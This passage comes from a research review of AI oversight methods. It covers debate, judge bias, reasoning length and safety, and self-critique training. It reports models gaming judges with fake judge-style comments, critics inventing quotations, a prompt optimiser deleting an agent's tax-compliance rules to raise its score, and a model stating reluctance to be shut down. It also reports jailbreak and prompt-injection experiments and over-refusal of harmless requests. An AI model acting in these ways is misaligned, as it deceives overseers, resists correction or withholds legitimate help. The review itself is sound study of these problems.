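Wen and colleagues suggest that people gain from higher levels because comparing two arguments is easier than assessing one from scratch. That can't be the whole explanation, since the models also compared pairs. The human chains had another advantage, which was that a new person with different knowledge could join at each level, while in the model chains one model wrote and judged everything.

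### Debate with human and model judges

The two main debate experiments of 2024 reached different results. Khan and colleagues let debaters read a passage that the judge could not see, and found that debate helped both human judges and weaker models acting as judges. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues mostly removed this difference in access and found that debate did not consistently beat asking the judge directly. It could lower accuracy when the judge was much weaker than the debaters, or was the same model. Elasky and colleagues point out that the benefit of debate also shrinks when judges can see the passage, which suggests that part of the gain comes from debaters quoting evidence the judge lacks.

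The apparent benefit of debate also depends on the baseline. Many studies compare it with "consultancy", in which a single adviser argues for an assigned answer that is wrong half the time. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes 2024 experiments in which judges agreed more often with stronger advisers and became less accurate as a result. Outperforming consultancy therefore does not show that debate is better than giving judges no advice.

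Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, measured each judge's opinion before and after a debate or advice from a single adviser. In the debates, two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued about little-known scientific and technical developments, with three short turns each. The researchers chose human judges so that about half began with a false belief about the general topic. Debate raised the judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while a single adviser left it about the same (51.3% before and 48.8% after). These percentages imply that the debate group had roughly 92 judges, of whom 38 were right before and 53 after. The improvement is statistically significant, but the final accuracy is not far above the 50% expected from guessing.

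Most of the model judges were more accurate before debate than people were after it, but people gained more from debate. With no planted beliefs, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that could be due to chance. Three other commercial models barely changed or improved slightly, and the small open-weight Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. High starting accuracy leaves models less room to improve here, as it does in revision.

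Whether people or models judge more accurately also depends on the set-up. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, used claims about COVID-19 and gave their model judges the demographic profiles and beliefs of particular people. After debate, these judges were right 78.5% of the time, and the human judges 70.1%.

Carro and colleagues also tried an extra stage in which human judges discussed the debate with one another. The judges' accuracy rose from 52.0% to 63.0% after they read the debate, and was 62.2% after the discussion. Group accuracy, based on a vote weighted by the judges' confidence, rose more, from 45.8% to 65.3%.

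### One critique or several rounds

Elasky and colleagues offer an explanation for these mixed results. In their version of debate, a proposer writes an answer, a critic agrees or disagrees with it, and a weaker model judges whether the answer is right. The judge sees the whole problem, so neither the proposer nor the critic has hidden evidence. They tested this setup on 976 programming problems and 120 visual puzzles, and compared it with a proposer that argued for its own answer without a critic.

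The researchers tested five pairs of models. In three of them, the critic raised the judge's macro-F1 score by 7 to 16 points. Macro-F1 averages how well a judge identifies right answers and how well it identifies wrong ones. In those pairs, the share of wrong answers that judges accepted fell by 7 to 10 percentage points. In the other two pairs, the critic made no difference.

The pairs that gained were those in which the critic was better than the unaided judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's claims. Neither condition held when GPT-OSS-20B judged the larger GPT-OSS model. Without a critic, GPT-OSS-20B worked through the problem itself in 67% to 82% of the correct verdicts that the researchers reviewed. With a critic, it did so in only 16% to 31%, and mostly summarised what the critic had said. An extra reviewer can thus lead an overseer to check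 less. Five pairs are too few to establish a general rule, and the two conditions were always both present or both absent, so the experiment can't show how much each one matters.

The critic's first statement produced the whole gain. When Elasky and colleagues removed the rebuttals from the three successful pairs, the judge's verdict stayed the same in 94% to 99% of cases. A second, one-sided advocate for the answer did not provide the same benefit on the programming problems, so the critic's benefit did not come only from extra computation.

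A rebuttal may still be useful during training. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model on mathematics problems, using verdicts from a weaker judge model as the reward. They trained one version only to solve the problems and another to also play a critic, which received a higher reward whenever the judge rejected the solution.

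The model trained without a critic soon learned reward hacking, raising the judge's score without solving more problems. It inserted comments written to look like the judge's own, and by 30% of the way through training it did so in about 90% of its solutions. The judge became worse at recognising correct answers, and accuracy fell from its peak. With a critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed near that level. Peak accuracy was 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% for a model trained with the real answers.

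Letting the solver reply to the critic made no difference with the ordinary judge. Kenton and colleagues then weakened the judge by turning off its step-by-step reasoning and limiting it to fewer than fifty words. With the reply, this weaker judge stayed reliable for longer, and the solver's accuracy almost matched what it had reached with the stronger judge and a single critique. In the debates, the critic made up quotations, and the solver responded with accusations and text in capital letters.

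In early trials without a word limit, the critic wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every debate, because the judge favoured long arguments. Kenton and colleagues think that training with debate will teach models to exploit the judge unless something limits the players.

### Do models favour their own answers?

A chain in which one model judges its own work also risks self-preference, a tendency to rate its own output above equally good or better work by others. This is hard to measure because a model that usually picks its own answers may simply write better ones. Researchers therefore began to count only the cases where the judge's own answer was wrong or inferior.

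Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, found a problem with that method too. A model that got a question wrong may be unable to tell which answer is right. If it guesses, it will vote for its own wrong answer about half the time, even if it doesn't favour itself. They added a control in which the judge saw another model's wrong answer in place of its own. Self-preference is how much more the judge favours its own wrong answer than the other model's.

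With this control, about half of the effects reported in four earlier studies lost statistical significance. The results for one family of models on a test of general helpfulness show how much the control can change a study's findings.

| Judge | Support for its own inferior answer | Extra support compared with another model's inferior answer |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 49.8% | −0.2 points |
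| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 48.7% | −0.4 points |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 41.4% | −2.3 points |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 37.6% | 4.9 points |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 24.9% | 9.2 points |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 22.3% | 11.9 points |

The larger judges showed more self-preference than the smallest one, which looks the most biased by the old measure but seems to have been guessing. However, three other models voted on which answers were inferior. A large model's answers may have been better than the substitutes even when they were voted inferior, which would make its self-preference look greater than it was.

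Using a different model as the judge does not fully prevent favouritism if the judge is related to the model being judged. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) had judges from four open-weight families compare answers from all four families, though no judge saw its own answers. To hold answer quality constant, it measured how much more support each family's answers received from the judge of that family than from the other three judges. The difference averaged 6.7 percentage points and ranged from 3.4 for Llama to 8.4 for Gemma. Familiarity may explain part of this difference. Text from a judge's own family was about twice as predictable to that judge, word by word, and adjusting for this reduced the estimated effect by 61%.

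The order of the answers mattered far more. When Awuni and colleagues swapped the two answers, the judges chose a different winner 55.4% of the time. A judge who tossed a coin would do so half the time, so a higher rate means that position influenced the choice. Researchers can correct for this by asking in both orders, but when the verdicts conflict, they learn only that the judge had no stable preference.

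### Do models make the same mistakes?

Even an impartial judge is of little use if it shares the author's blind spots. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how far models' errors overlap beyond what chance would produce. Their starting point was a standard formula:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

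If two models are each right 90% of the time and their errors are independent, both will be right on 81% of questions and both wrong on 1%, so the expected agreement is 82%. A κ of 0 means they agree only this often. If κ were 0.5, they would agree on 91% of questions and both be wrong on 5.5%. The second model would then be wrong on 55% of the questions that the first got wrong, compared with 10% if their errors were independent. Goel and colleagues' version also counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement and accounts for each model's confidence.

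Researchers had nine models judge other models' written answers to difficult exam questions, without an answer key. Judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them, and the correlation between marks and similarity averaged 0.84. Part of this is because more accurate models also tend to resemble good judges, but a correlation between 0.35 and 0.65 remained after the researchers allowed for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from its small relative Qwen2.5-7B as correct and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, even though the small Qwen model scored 41% on a multiple-choice version of the questions and the Llama model scored 51%.

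Goel and colleagues compared 130 models and found that the more accurate ones made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers. The models all date from early 2025 or before, so the result may not hold for current ones. If the trend has continued, checking one frontier model with another developer's is a less independent test than one might expect.

Carro and colleagues found that discussion made panels of model judges less accurate when the judges were copies of one model, but more accurate when the panel mixed several models. They planted a true or a false belief in each judge and had the panel discuss a debate they had all read. When three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 had to reach agreement, discussion lowered accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%. Even panels in which two of the three judges started with the true belief fell from 92.6% to 81.9%. Accuracy also fell, from 50.9%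 to 48.1%, among seven copies that did not have to agree, but it rose from 58.3% to 64.3% in panels of seven drawn from several models. The mixed panels also had varied demographic personas, which may have contributed to the gain.

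## Experiments on longer reasoning and safety behaviour

A reasoning model can check itself before it answers. It can work out what a request is for, recall the rule that applies and abandon a bad plan. If it does this well, longer reasoning should make it answer fewer harmful requests without refusing more harmless ones. Experiments need to measure both kinds of mistake, because a model can easily make fewer of one by making more of the other.

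### Teaching a model to reason about its rules

OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes how the company trained its o-series reasoning models to do this kind of checking. Earlier methods used written safety rules only to label training examples, so a model had to infer the rules from the examples. Deliberative alignment teaches the model the text of the rules.

OpenAI first trained a reasoning model to be helpful, with no safety data. It then gave the model requests with the relevant rules, collected its reasoning and answers, and filtered them using a second model that could also see the rules. Before training on these examples, OpenAI deleted the rules from the prompts, so the model had to learn to recall them. Finally, it used reinforcement learning, with the second model's scores as part of the reward.

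The resulting model, o1, gave fewer harmful answers to manipulative requests than GPT-4o and other models of the time, and it also refused fewer harmless requests. But o1 differed from those models in its training as well as its reasoning, so the comparison can't show how much of the improvement came from reasoning while answering.

### Giving the same model more time

Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025), in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, attacked two OpenAI models, o1-preview and o1-mini, while varying how much each model reasoned. They did not train the models against the attacks. In one task, the model had to solve a maths problem and ignore a marked passage, which the attacker used to try to make it answer 42, the right answer plus one, or seven times the right answer. For any fixed amount of effort by the attacker, the attack's success rate tended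 towards zero as the model reasoned more. Instructions planted in a web page also stopped working in most settings once the model reasoned for long enough.

A little extra reasoning sometimes helped the attacker at first. For example, when an attacker wants the model to answer with seven times the correct solution, the model has to be able to solve the problem first.

For harmful requests, longer reasoning made the models more resistant to a fixed collection of known manipulations, but it made little difference against a program that could reword its request up to 25 times. The program usually succeeded within a few attempts. Zaremba and colleagues think that many of the reworded requests were for information with legitimate uses, so answering them may not have broken any rule. They compare the model to a judge, who can apply a clear law more reliably with more time but cannot fix an unclear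 one.

They also had 40 people try to make o1-preview break its content rules at five reasoning levels, without telling them which level they faced. Participants needed an average of 11.0 tries per success at the lowest level and 22.6 at the highest. The averages for the three levels in between were 16.8, 15.6 and 15.9, so the improvement was not steady. Each average comes from only about 20 successful prompts. When the researchers reused successful prompts at other levels, 36% worked at the lowest level and 19% at the highest, with almost no change over the top three levels.

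Open-weight models show the same difference between clear and unclear rules. Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, tested 12 of them with reasoning limits from 100 to 16,000 tokens. They cut the reasoning off at the limit, or added the word "Wait" if a model tried to stop early. When the prompt explicitly told QwQ-32B to ignore stray instructions inside a document, it did so about 35% of the time with the shortest limit and about 75% with the longest. Refusal of harmful requests hardly changed with reasoning length, and Qwen3-8B refused about 70% of them throughout. Longer reasoning seems to help a model apply an explicit rule in its prompt much more than it helps the model decide what a vague rule covers.

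The reasoning itself became less safe, however. When Wu, Xiang and colleagues examined the working instead of the final answer, R1-Qwen-14B's success at keeping out the stray instructions fell from about 90% to below 20%. Some of this follows from length alone. If each token has a chance p of being unsafe, a text of L tokens contains at least one unsafe token with probability

1 − (1 − p)^L

If the chance of going wrong stays at one in 10,000 for each token, the chance of going wrong at least once is about 1% over 100 tokens and 80% over 16,000. How much this matters depends on whether an attacker can read the reasoning and whether the system can act on it partway through, for example by calling a tool.

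Later models have the same limitation. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (Fu, Shahgir and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. More reasoning effort made the models better at refusing harmful aims that they had to infer from a long text, but they still gave some unsafe answers.

Models probably differ partly because they start from different levels of robustness. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) reports that extra reasoning helped most in models that were already robust, and that model size did not explain the pattern. The paper hypothesises that reasoning is more useful when the parts of an attacked input resemble the model's training data. If so, light training on attacked inputs would make later reasoning more effective, and adding reasoning to a poorly prepared model would achieve little.

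### Does the reasoning make the decision?

A model may write several paragraphs about whether to help when its answer is already nearly settled. Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026), in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, looked for signs of this in four open-weight models with 7 to 20 billion parameters. They trained a simple classifier on each model's internal activity at the first token of its reasoning. The classifier predicted whether the model would eventually refuse with a balanced accuracy of 76% to 88%, compared with 50% for guessing, although the first word itself had almost no predictive value.

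Many requests are easy to judge, so early predictability is not necessarily a fault. Ri and colleagues therefore also tested whether later reasoning could change the outcome. They cut the reasoning off at various points and generated eight final answers from each. They measured disagreement among the eight as 4q(1 − q), where q is the share that refuse. This score is 0 when all eight agree and 1 when they split evenly. The average score was already below 0.2 after the first fifth of the reasoning and fell further as more was included.

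The researchers then examined passages where the reasoning shifted, for instance from leaning towards refusal to leaning towards help. Such shifts appeared in 15% to 34% of responses, depending on the model. Between 71% and 92% of them had no detectable effect on the final answer. When a shift did have an effect, it nearly always moved the answer in the direction the text suggested, so these models' deliberation does sometimes affect their answers, but not often.

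Turning reasoning on left the usual outcome unchanged for 70% to 97% of requests, and no model improved on both harmful and harmless requests. Three of the models became more willing to help with both kinds, and GPT-OSS-20B became less willing. Reasoning mostly changed how readily the models refused, without making them better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones.

*Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models by Promoting Safety Decision-Making before Chain-of-Thought Generation* (2026) reports that three sizes of DeepSeek-R1 gave fewer harmful answers as their reasoning became shorter, and fewest with reasoning switched off. This suggests that reasoning makes models less safe, but a count of harmful answers can't show whether reasoning had impaired the models' judgement or had only made them more willing to help with everything. On one set of requests, harmful answers fell steadily as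 the reasoning limit dropped from 1,024 tokens, while on another they fell mostly at extremely short lengths. Wu, Xiang and colleagues never set a limit below 100 tokens, which may be one reason they found no such effect.

The content of a model's reasoning may affect its safety more than the length does. *RAPO* (2026) found that models devoted a larger share of their reasoning to safety before successful refusals than before harmful answers. It presents a training method that rewards more safety analysis for riskier requests. But the causation could run the other way, because a model that is already likely to refuse may write more about safety.

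Ri and colleagues tested nine methods for improving safety reasoning, including RAPO, on all four models. Three of the methods insert reminders or checks into the reasoning, and six involve further training. None of the 36 combinations reduced both harmful answers and unnecessary refusals. These are three of the largest changes, measured on deliberately difficult requests:

| Model and method | Harmful requests answered | Harmless requests refused |
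|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B with ThinkSafe, which trains a model on safety reasoning it wrote itself | 86.9% → 30.9% | 6.0% → 44.6% |
| Olmo-3-7B-Think with RAPO | 70.6% → 17.7% | 21.2% → 49.9% |
| GPT-OSS-20B with STAR-1, which trains a model on 1,000 examples of reasoning about written policies | 26.5% → 71.7% | 44.9% → 14.8% |

STAR-1 is the closest of the three to deliberative alignment, and it made GPT-OSS-20B answer many more harmful requests. But it is a much smaller procedure and lacks OpenAI's reinforcement learning stage, so its failure is only weak evidence about the original method. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) is more favourable to that method and attributes unsafe behaviour to the base model underneath the safety training.

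The results for o1 and the four open models are compatible. Training a model to reason about rules could make it safer by changing its first reaction to a request, even if the reasoning it writes afterwards rarely changes the outcome. But Zaremba and colleagues varied only the reasoning at answering time, and their experiments show that it matters for some models and tasks.

### Tasks that get harder with more thought

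Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) set out to build tasks on which longer reasoning lowers accuracy in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*. In the simplest task, the model is told that it has an apple and an orange, then shown irrelevant statements about probability or a piece of Python code, and finally asked how many fruits it has. The answer is always two. A variant imitates famous puzzles, for example by giving the probability that two people in a room share a birthday and then asking how many rooms there are.

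In another task, the model predicts a student's grade from habits such as hours of study and sleep. The last task uses logic puzzles, on grids from five by five to eight by eight, in which clues determine who has which property.

The researchers varied reasoning length in two ways. In the forced version, they asked for a particular amount of reasoning, using a token budget or a setting such as "low" or "high". In the natural version, they set no budget, collected five answers to each question and ranked them from shortest to longest. The forced version is better evidence about the effect of length, because in the natural version the model's confusion may cause both a long answer and a mistake.

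With forced reasoning, Claude Opus 4's accuracy on the fruit questions fell from nearly 100% to between 85% and 90% with mathematical distractions, and to about 80% with code distractions. It would consider the simple answer, then return to the irrelevant details. OpenAI's o3 was stable with the mathematical distractions but did badly on the imitation puzzles when it could recognise them. Adding distractions to these puzzles improved its score, apparently by disguising them. DeepSeek-R1's accuracy stayed steady under forced reasoning. But when the model set the length of its own answers, its accuracy with five mathematical distractions fell from 70% on the shortest answers to 30% on the longest.

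On the grades task, longer reasoning led Claude Opus 4 to rely less on study hours, which had a 0.73 correlation with the actual grades, and more on weaker predictors such as sleep and stress. Showing the model other students' habits and grades largely corrected this.

On the logic puzzles, naturally longer answers were less accurate for Claude Opus 4, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, while forced reasoning gave mixed results. Gema and colleagues suggest that models allocate their reasoning badly when its length is left to them. They found that in the longest answers, models tried every possible arrangement and kept doubting sound deductions. But the difference between natural and forced reasoning could be explained equally well by models writing more when they are stuck. Some long reasoning is just repetition. In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) found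 that one small model, when it always chose its most likely next token, repeated itself at length in 30% of its responses to competition problems.

These results do not show that longer reasoning is harmful in general. Gema and colleagues designed the tasks to expose weaknesses, and the same models remained highly accurate on standard arithmetic tests as they reasoned for longer.

### Questions about being switched off

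Gema and colleagues also gave the models 15 sets of questions about attitudes relevant to safety, including one set about survival. In a typical survival question, developers have built a better assistant and plan to unplug the current one, and the model must say whether it is okay with that. As forced reasoning grew longer, the share of answers accepting shutdown fell from 60% to 47% for Claude Sonnet 4, rose from 72% to 76% for o3, and stayed at 71% to 72% for DeepSeek-R1.

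The researchers focused on this set because its trends were clear. Most of the other sets gave flat or noisy results, and Claude Sonnet 4 was the only model with a consistent decline on the survival questions. With so many combinations of models and questions, a few trends could arise by chance, so the result is better treated as a reason to test further than as evidence of a general effect of reasoning.

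It is also unclear what the 13-point fall measures. Without reasoning, Claude Sonnet 4 typically replied that it had no feelings about its continued operation, and accepted being unplugged. With a reasoning budget of 16,384 tokens, it described a "subtle reluctance", said it was unsure whether this was genuine or simulated, and often chose the option that it was not okay with being unplugged. The longer reasoning may have revealed a disposition that the short reply hid, or it may have produced a fuller answer to a question about feelings, which the model then had to reduce to one of two options.

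The second explanation fits the other evidence somewhat better. Even with a budget of 1,024 tokens, the model acknowledged some preference for continuing, but it discussed this in terms of usefulness. With more tokens, its language became more introspective and emotional. But its choices changed too, so it was not just writing more.

Neither explanation shows that the model would resist being switched off. Blandfort and Pawar found almost no correlation between models' predictions of their own behaviour and what they did, and these questions measure only the attitude a model states. Researchers could test for resistance by giving the model a chance to interfere with a shutdown and varying how long it reasons before acting.

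### Consistent and inconsistent errors

If longer reasoning does make a model fail, it could fail in the same way every time or differently on each attempt. A consistent failure might mean that the model is pursuing a wrong goal, whereas an inconsistent one looks more like an accident. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, separate the two using a standard formula from statistics:

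error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much its answers differ between attempts. Error-incoherence is variance divided by total error.

Suppose that two models answer 100 two-option questions many times, and each is wrong 20% of the time. The first always gets the same 20 questions wrong, so its error is all bias and its incoherence is 0%. The second gets every question wrong on one attempt in five. Measured by squared error, its bias² is 0.08 and its variance 0.32, which makes its incoherence 80%. (The main results use a different measure of error, but squared error gave similar patterns.)

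Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, usually with at least 30 attempts per question. Across science questions, coding tasks and safety questions, the models were more incoherent on those where their average reasoning was longer. However, models also reason for longer on harder questions, which they get wrong more often. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* argues that the paper's experiments do not establish its conclusion.

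Consistent error can grow even when inconsistent error makes up a rising share of the total. For example, if total error grows from 0.20 to 0.50 on harder questions and the inconsistent share rises from 50% to 70%, consistent error grows from 0.10 to 0.15.

To control for difficulty, the researchers compared longer and shorter attempts at the same question. The longer half had about the same accuracy but much higher incoherence, meaning that a larger share of its error was inconsistent.

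Larger reasoning budgets, by contrast, raised accuracy and slightly reduced incoherence in every model except Claude Sonnet 4. Hägele and colleagues suggest that larger budgets may help models backtrack and correct their errors. Although an attempt that happens to run long is a warning sign, that is a poor reason to give a model less time.

Averaging several answers reduces only inconsistent errors. Averaging o4-mini's answers to science questions reduced variance in inverse proportion to the number of answers, so an average of ten had about a tenth of the variance, but bias stayed the same. Agents often can't use this remedy because some actions, such as sending an email, can't be repeated and averaged.

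Hägele and colleagues conclude that failures of advanced AI on complex tasks are more likely to resemble industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* objects that incoherence, the share of a model's error that is random, is of little use for judging danger. A very accurate model has high incoherence if its few errors are nearly all random, while a broken model that always gives the same answer has none.

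The choice of tasks also limits what the experiments can show about wrong goals. Consistent scheming would add to bias, but science questions and coding tests give a model little occasion to scheme. Hägele and colleagues believe that the training objectives for their tasks matched what developers wanted. Safety researchers worry most about cases where the two differ, and there Hägele and colleagues expect bias to dominate as models become more capable.

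### Alignment collapse

The strongest claim that longer reasoning does harm comes from a different team. Wu, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Does Deeper Reasoning Compromise Alignment?*, report that it can cause "alignment collapse". They let models reason for up to 0, 2,048 or 4,096 tokens and compared accuracy on ordinary problems with accuracy on the same problems after a disturbance. One disturbance added irrelevant nonsense, and the other wrapped the problem in nested scenarios. If A is accuracy on the ordinary problems and A′ is accuracy on the disturbed ones, the alignment loss rate is

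(A − A′) / A × 100%

The results for Qwen3-14B on competition mathematics with nested scenarios show the effect most clearly.

| Reasoning limit | Ordinary problems | Disturbed problems | Alignment loss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.7% | 28.8% | 9.2% |
| 2,048 tokens | 40.0% | 31.7% | 20.8% |
| 4,096 tokens | 49.2% | 32.9% | 33.1% |

Accuracy on the disturbed problems rose at each step, so the longest reasoning was still the best choice for solving them. The loss rate more than tripled because longer reasoning helped much more with the ordinary problems, and that difference counts as a loss.

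The same is true of nearly all their results. They report eight series of this kind, across four models and two sets of problems, each with two increases in reasoning length. Accuracy on the disturbed problems rose in 15 of the 16 increases. The exception was Qwen3-14B on logic problems with added nonsense, where it fell from 79.6% to 73.3% between 2,048 and 4,096 tokens while accuracy on the ordinary problems rose slightly. The loss rate alone would not distinguish this real loss from the other cases.

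The size of the effect varied widely between models. With added nonsense, Claude Haiku 4.5's loss rate on competition mathematics rose only from 3.1% to 5.4%. GLM4.6, which solved nearly all the logic problems, lost at most 0.3 points at any length.

Wu, Xiong and colleagues attribute the loss to "attention dilution", in which the original question gets a smaller share of the model's attention as the reasoning grows. This may well explain why a model becomes easier to distract, and would also fit the fruit-counting results. But a maths problem surrounded by nonsense tests whether a model can ignore distractions, and a model could fail that test without breaking a safety rule.

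They also tested refusal, which is closer to what "alignment" usually means. Reasoning barely affected how often models refused plainly worded harmful requests, but it usually made them less likely to refuse disguised ones. Zaremba and colleagues, by contrast, found that longer reasoning made o1-preview and o1-mini more resistant to known manipulations. The two teams tested different models and different attacks, so whether extra reasoning protects a model may depend on its training.

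## Experiments that train models on their own critiques

Critiques can also be used as training data, in which case their mistakes have a lasting effect on the model's weights. Random mistakes partly cancel out over thousands of examples, but consistent ones do not. For example, a judge that always favours long answers teaches the model to write them. If the trained model then judges the next batch, the bias can grow with each round.

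A developer who notices the problem can return to an earlier copy of the model, but it is hard to notice because the scores that would normally reveal it come from the judge that caused it. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* describes a similar failure in a 2026 system that rewrote an agent's prompt without changing its weights. One wrongly labelled test case made correct behaviour look like an error, and the system deleted the agent's tax-compliance rules to raise its score. Anyone who read the prompt could see that the rules were gone, but they could not have spotted such a change by reading a model's weights.

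### Constitutional AI

In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) trained an Anthropic assistant to avoid harmful answers without using human labels of harm. They replaced the labels with 16 short principles, which they called a "constitution".

The first of two training stages began with an assistant trained only to be helpful, and with about 183,000 requests designed to draw out harmful answers. In the paper's example, a user wants to get into a neighbour's wifi and the assistant recommends an app. Given a prompt based on one of the principles, the assistant then criticises its answer, writing that getting into the wifi would invade the neighbour's privacy and might be illegal. When prompted to rewrite the answer, it advises against the idea. The researchers ran four such revision rounds per request, drawing a principle at random each time. They then trained a fresh model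 on the revisions from every round, mixed with ordinary helpful answers.

In the second stage, the new model wrote two answers to each request, and a feedback model picked the less harmful one according to a randomly chosen principle. These choices and about 135,000 human choices about helpfulness trained a preference model to score answers. Reinforcement learning then rewarded the assistant for high scores.

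Bai and colleagues scored each round of revision with preference models trained on human judgements. The harmlessness score rose with every revision and the helpfulness score fell, while a combined score rose. Some of the fall in helpfulness is intended, since a "helpful" answer to the wifi question contains hacking advice. In the samples the researchers read, the first revision removed most of the harm and the benefit of later ones was less obvious. They also warn that preference models become less reliable at high scores, so the later gains are the least certain.

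The critiques may have mattered little for large models. When Bai and colleagues asked for revisions without critiques, small models produced more harmful revisions, but large models did about as well as before. The largest model, with 52 billion parameters, often wrote inaccurate or overstated critiques, yet its revisions were generally less harmful than its first answers. The researchers kept the critiques partly because they might make the model's reasoning easier to inspect, although inaccurate critiques may not reflect that reasoning reliably.

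At a given level of helpfulness, crowdworkers judged the final assistant less harmful than assistants trained on human labels of harm. The comparison is somewhat biased towards the new method, because the crowdworkers were told to prefer answers that engaged with the request over evasive ones, while the older human labels had probably rewarded evasion.

Too much training against the preference model made the assistant scold users and add stock phrases, such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for", to most of its answers to hostile requests. Longer reasoning by the feedback model improved its choices on a test set but raised its confidence in them to near certainty. An assistant trained on such confident labels gave more extreme answers. Capping the recorded confidence at 60% gave better results.

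### Models that reward themselves

Constitutional AI kept its preference model fixed while the assistant learned. In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) used one model as both assistant and judge, so the judge changed during training too. They first trained Llama 2 70B on a few thousand human-written answers and on examples of how to score an answer out of five. In each round, the model wrote four answers to every new prompt and scored each answer three times. The answers with the highest and lowest average scores formed a pair for direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes the preferred answer more likely and the other less likely.

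After the initial training, the model beat GPT-4 Turbo in 9.9% of comparisons, with GPT-4 as the judge. One round of self-rewarding raised this to 15.4% and a second to 20.4%. The model also became slightly better at judging answers, as its agreement with human rankings rose from 78.7% to 81.7%. But its answers more than doubled in length, and judges tend to favour long answers. Its accuracy on grade-school maths fell from 60.3% to 57.7% over the same two rounds. As when models revise their answers at answering time, the gains were mostly in qualities that readers judge by preference. Yuan and colleagues expected the gains to level off in practice.

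*Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) attributes the levelling off to a judge that doesn't improve as fast as the answers do, and adds a level of critique to train the judge. A single model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, writes seven answers to a prompt and judges each one 11 times. It then acts as a "meta-judge", comparing pairs of its judgements of the answer whose marks varied most. The best and worst judgements form a training pair for the judge, just as the best and worst answers do for the writer. To keep answers from getting longer, the method picks the shortest of those with similarly high marks.

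The table shows how often the model beat GPT-4 Turbo, adjusted for answer length.

| Training round | Self-rewarding | With a meta-judge |
|---|---|---|
| Before the first | 25.5% | 25.5% |
| 1 | 26.9% | 27.9% |
| 2 | 30.4% | 32.7% |
| 3 | 34.9% | 35.5% |
| 4 | 35.5% | 39.4% |

By the fourth round of training, self-rewarding had nearly stopped improving the model, while the version with a meta-judge was still improving. The meta-judge version led by four points then, but its lead had been only 0.6 points a round earlier. On a set of harder questions, it finished with 29.1% against 27.3% for self-rewarding, each with a margin of error of about two points.

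The evidence on the judge is less encouraging. The meta-judge preferred the judgement with the higher mark 63% of the time in the first round and 98% in the second. After two rounds of training on these preferences, the judge's average mark rose from 4.1 to more than 4.7 out of five. All the answers it marked came from the original model, so better answers can't explain the rise. The meta-judge also came to favour the judgement it read first. When two judgements gave the same mark, it chose the one it had read first 48% of the time in the first round and 88% in the second.

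These biases blocked further improvement in the judge, and the researchers trained only the writer in the last two rounds. The judge's agreement with human rankings rose at first but did not keep rising. On one test of agreement with GPT-4, the final judge scored 64.5% with the meta-judge and 64.4% without it. On another, with only 170 pairs of answers, the scores were 57.4% with it and 53.0% without it. The extra level of critique may have improved the answers, but it did not reliably produce a better judge.

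### The gap between generating and verifying

A model can learn from its own judgements only if they separate good answers from bad ones. *Mind the Gap* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) measures this ability as the generation-verification gap. The model answers a question many times, checks each answer and keeps those that pass. The gap is the accuracy of the answers it keeps minus the accuracy of all its answers.

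Suppose a model has a probability p of answering a question correctly, and its check accepts a share a of right answers and a share b of wrong ones. The gap is then

pa / (pa + (1 − p)b) − p

Suppose a model answers 60% of questions correctly, then accepts 90% of its right answers and 60% of its wrong ones. Of the answers it keeps, 69% are right, nine points more than before filtering. If it instead accepts 90% of both, the share of right answers stays at 60%, and training on the accepted answers gives it no information about which are correct.

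Song and colleagues measured the gap in several families of models trained only to predict text. In mathematics, the smallest models had almost no positive gap, even though they solved some of the problems. Among larger models, the gap as a share of the possible improvement grew with training compute, at least when the models reasoned before scoring an answer. When one model checked another's answers, the gap was larger with more able checkers and smaller with more able writers, whose remaining errors were harder to spot.

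The task mattered as much as the model. On factual questions the gap was below one point at every size, presumably because a model that doesn't know a fact can't check it either. On small sudoku puzzles, only models with about 70 billion parameters had a substantial gap, even though checking a solution should be much easier than finding one. Smaller models apparently couldn't carry out the check. Qwen-2 72B solved 8.8% of the puzzles, and filtering its answers raised this by 17 points.

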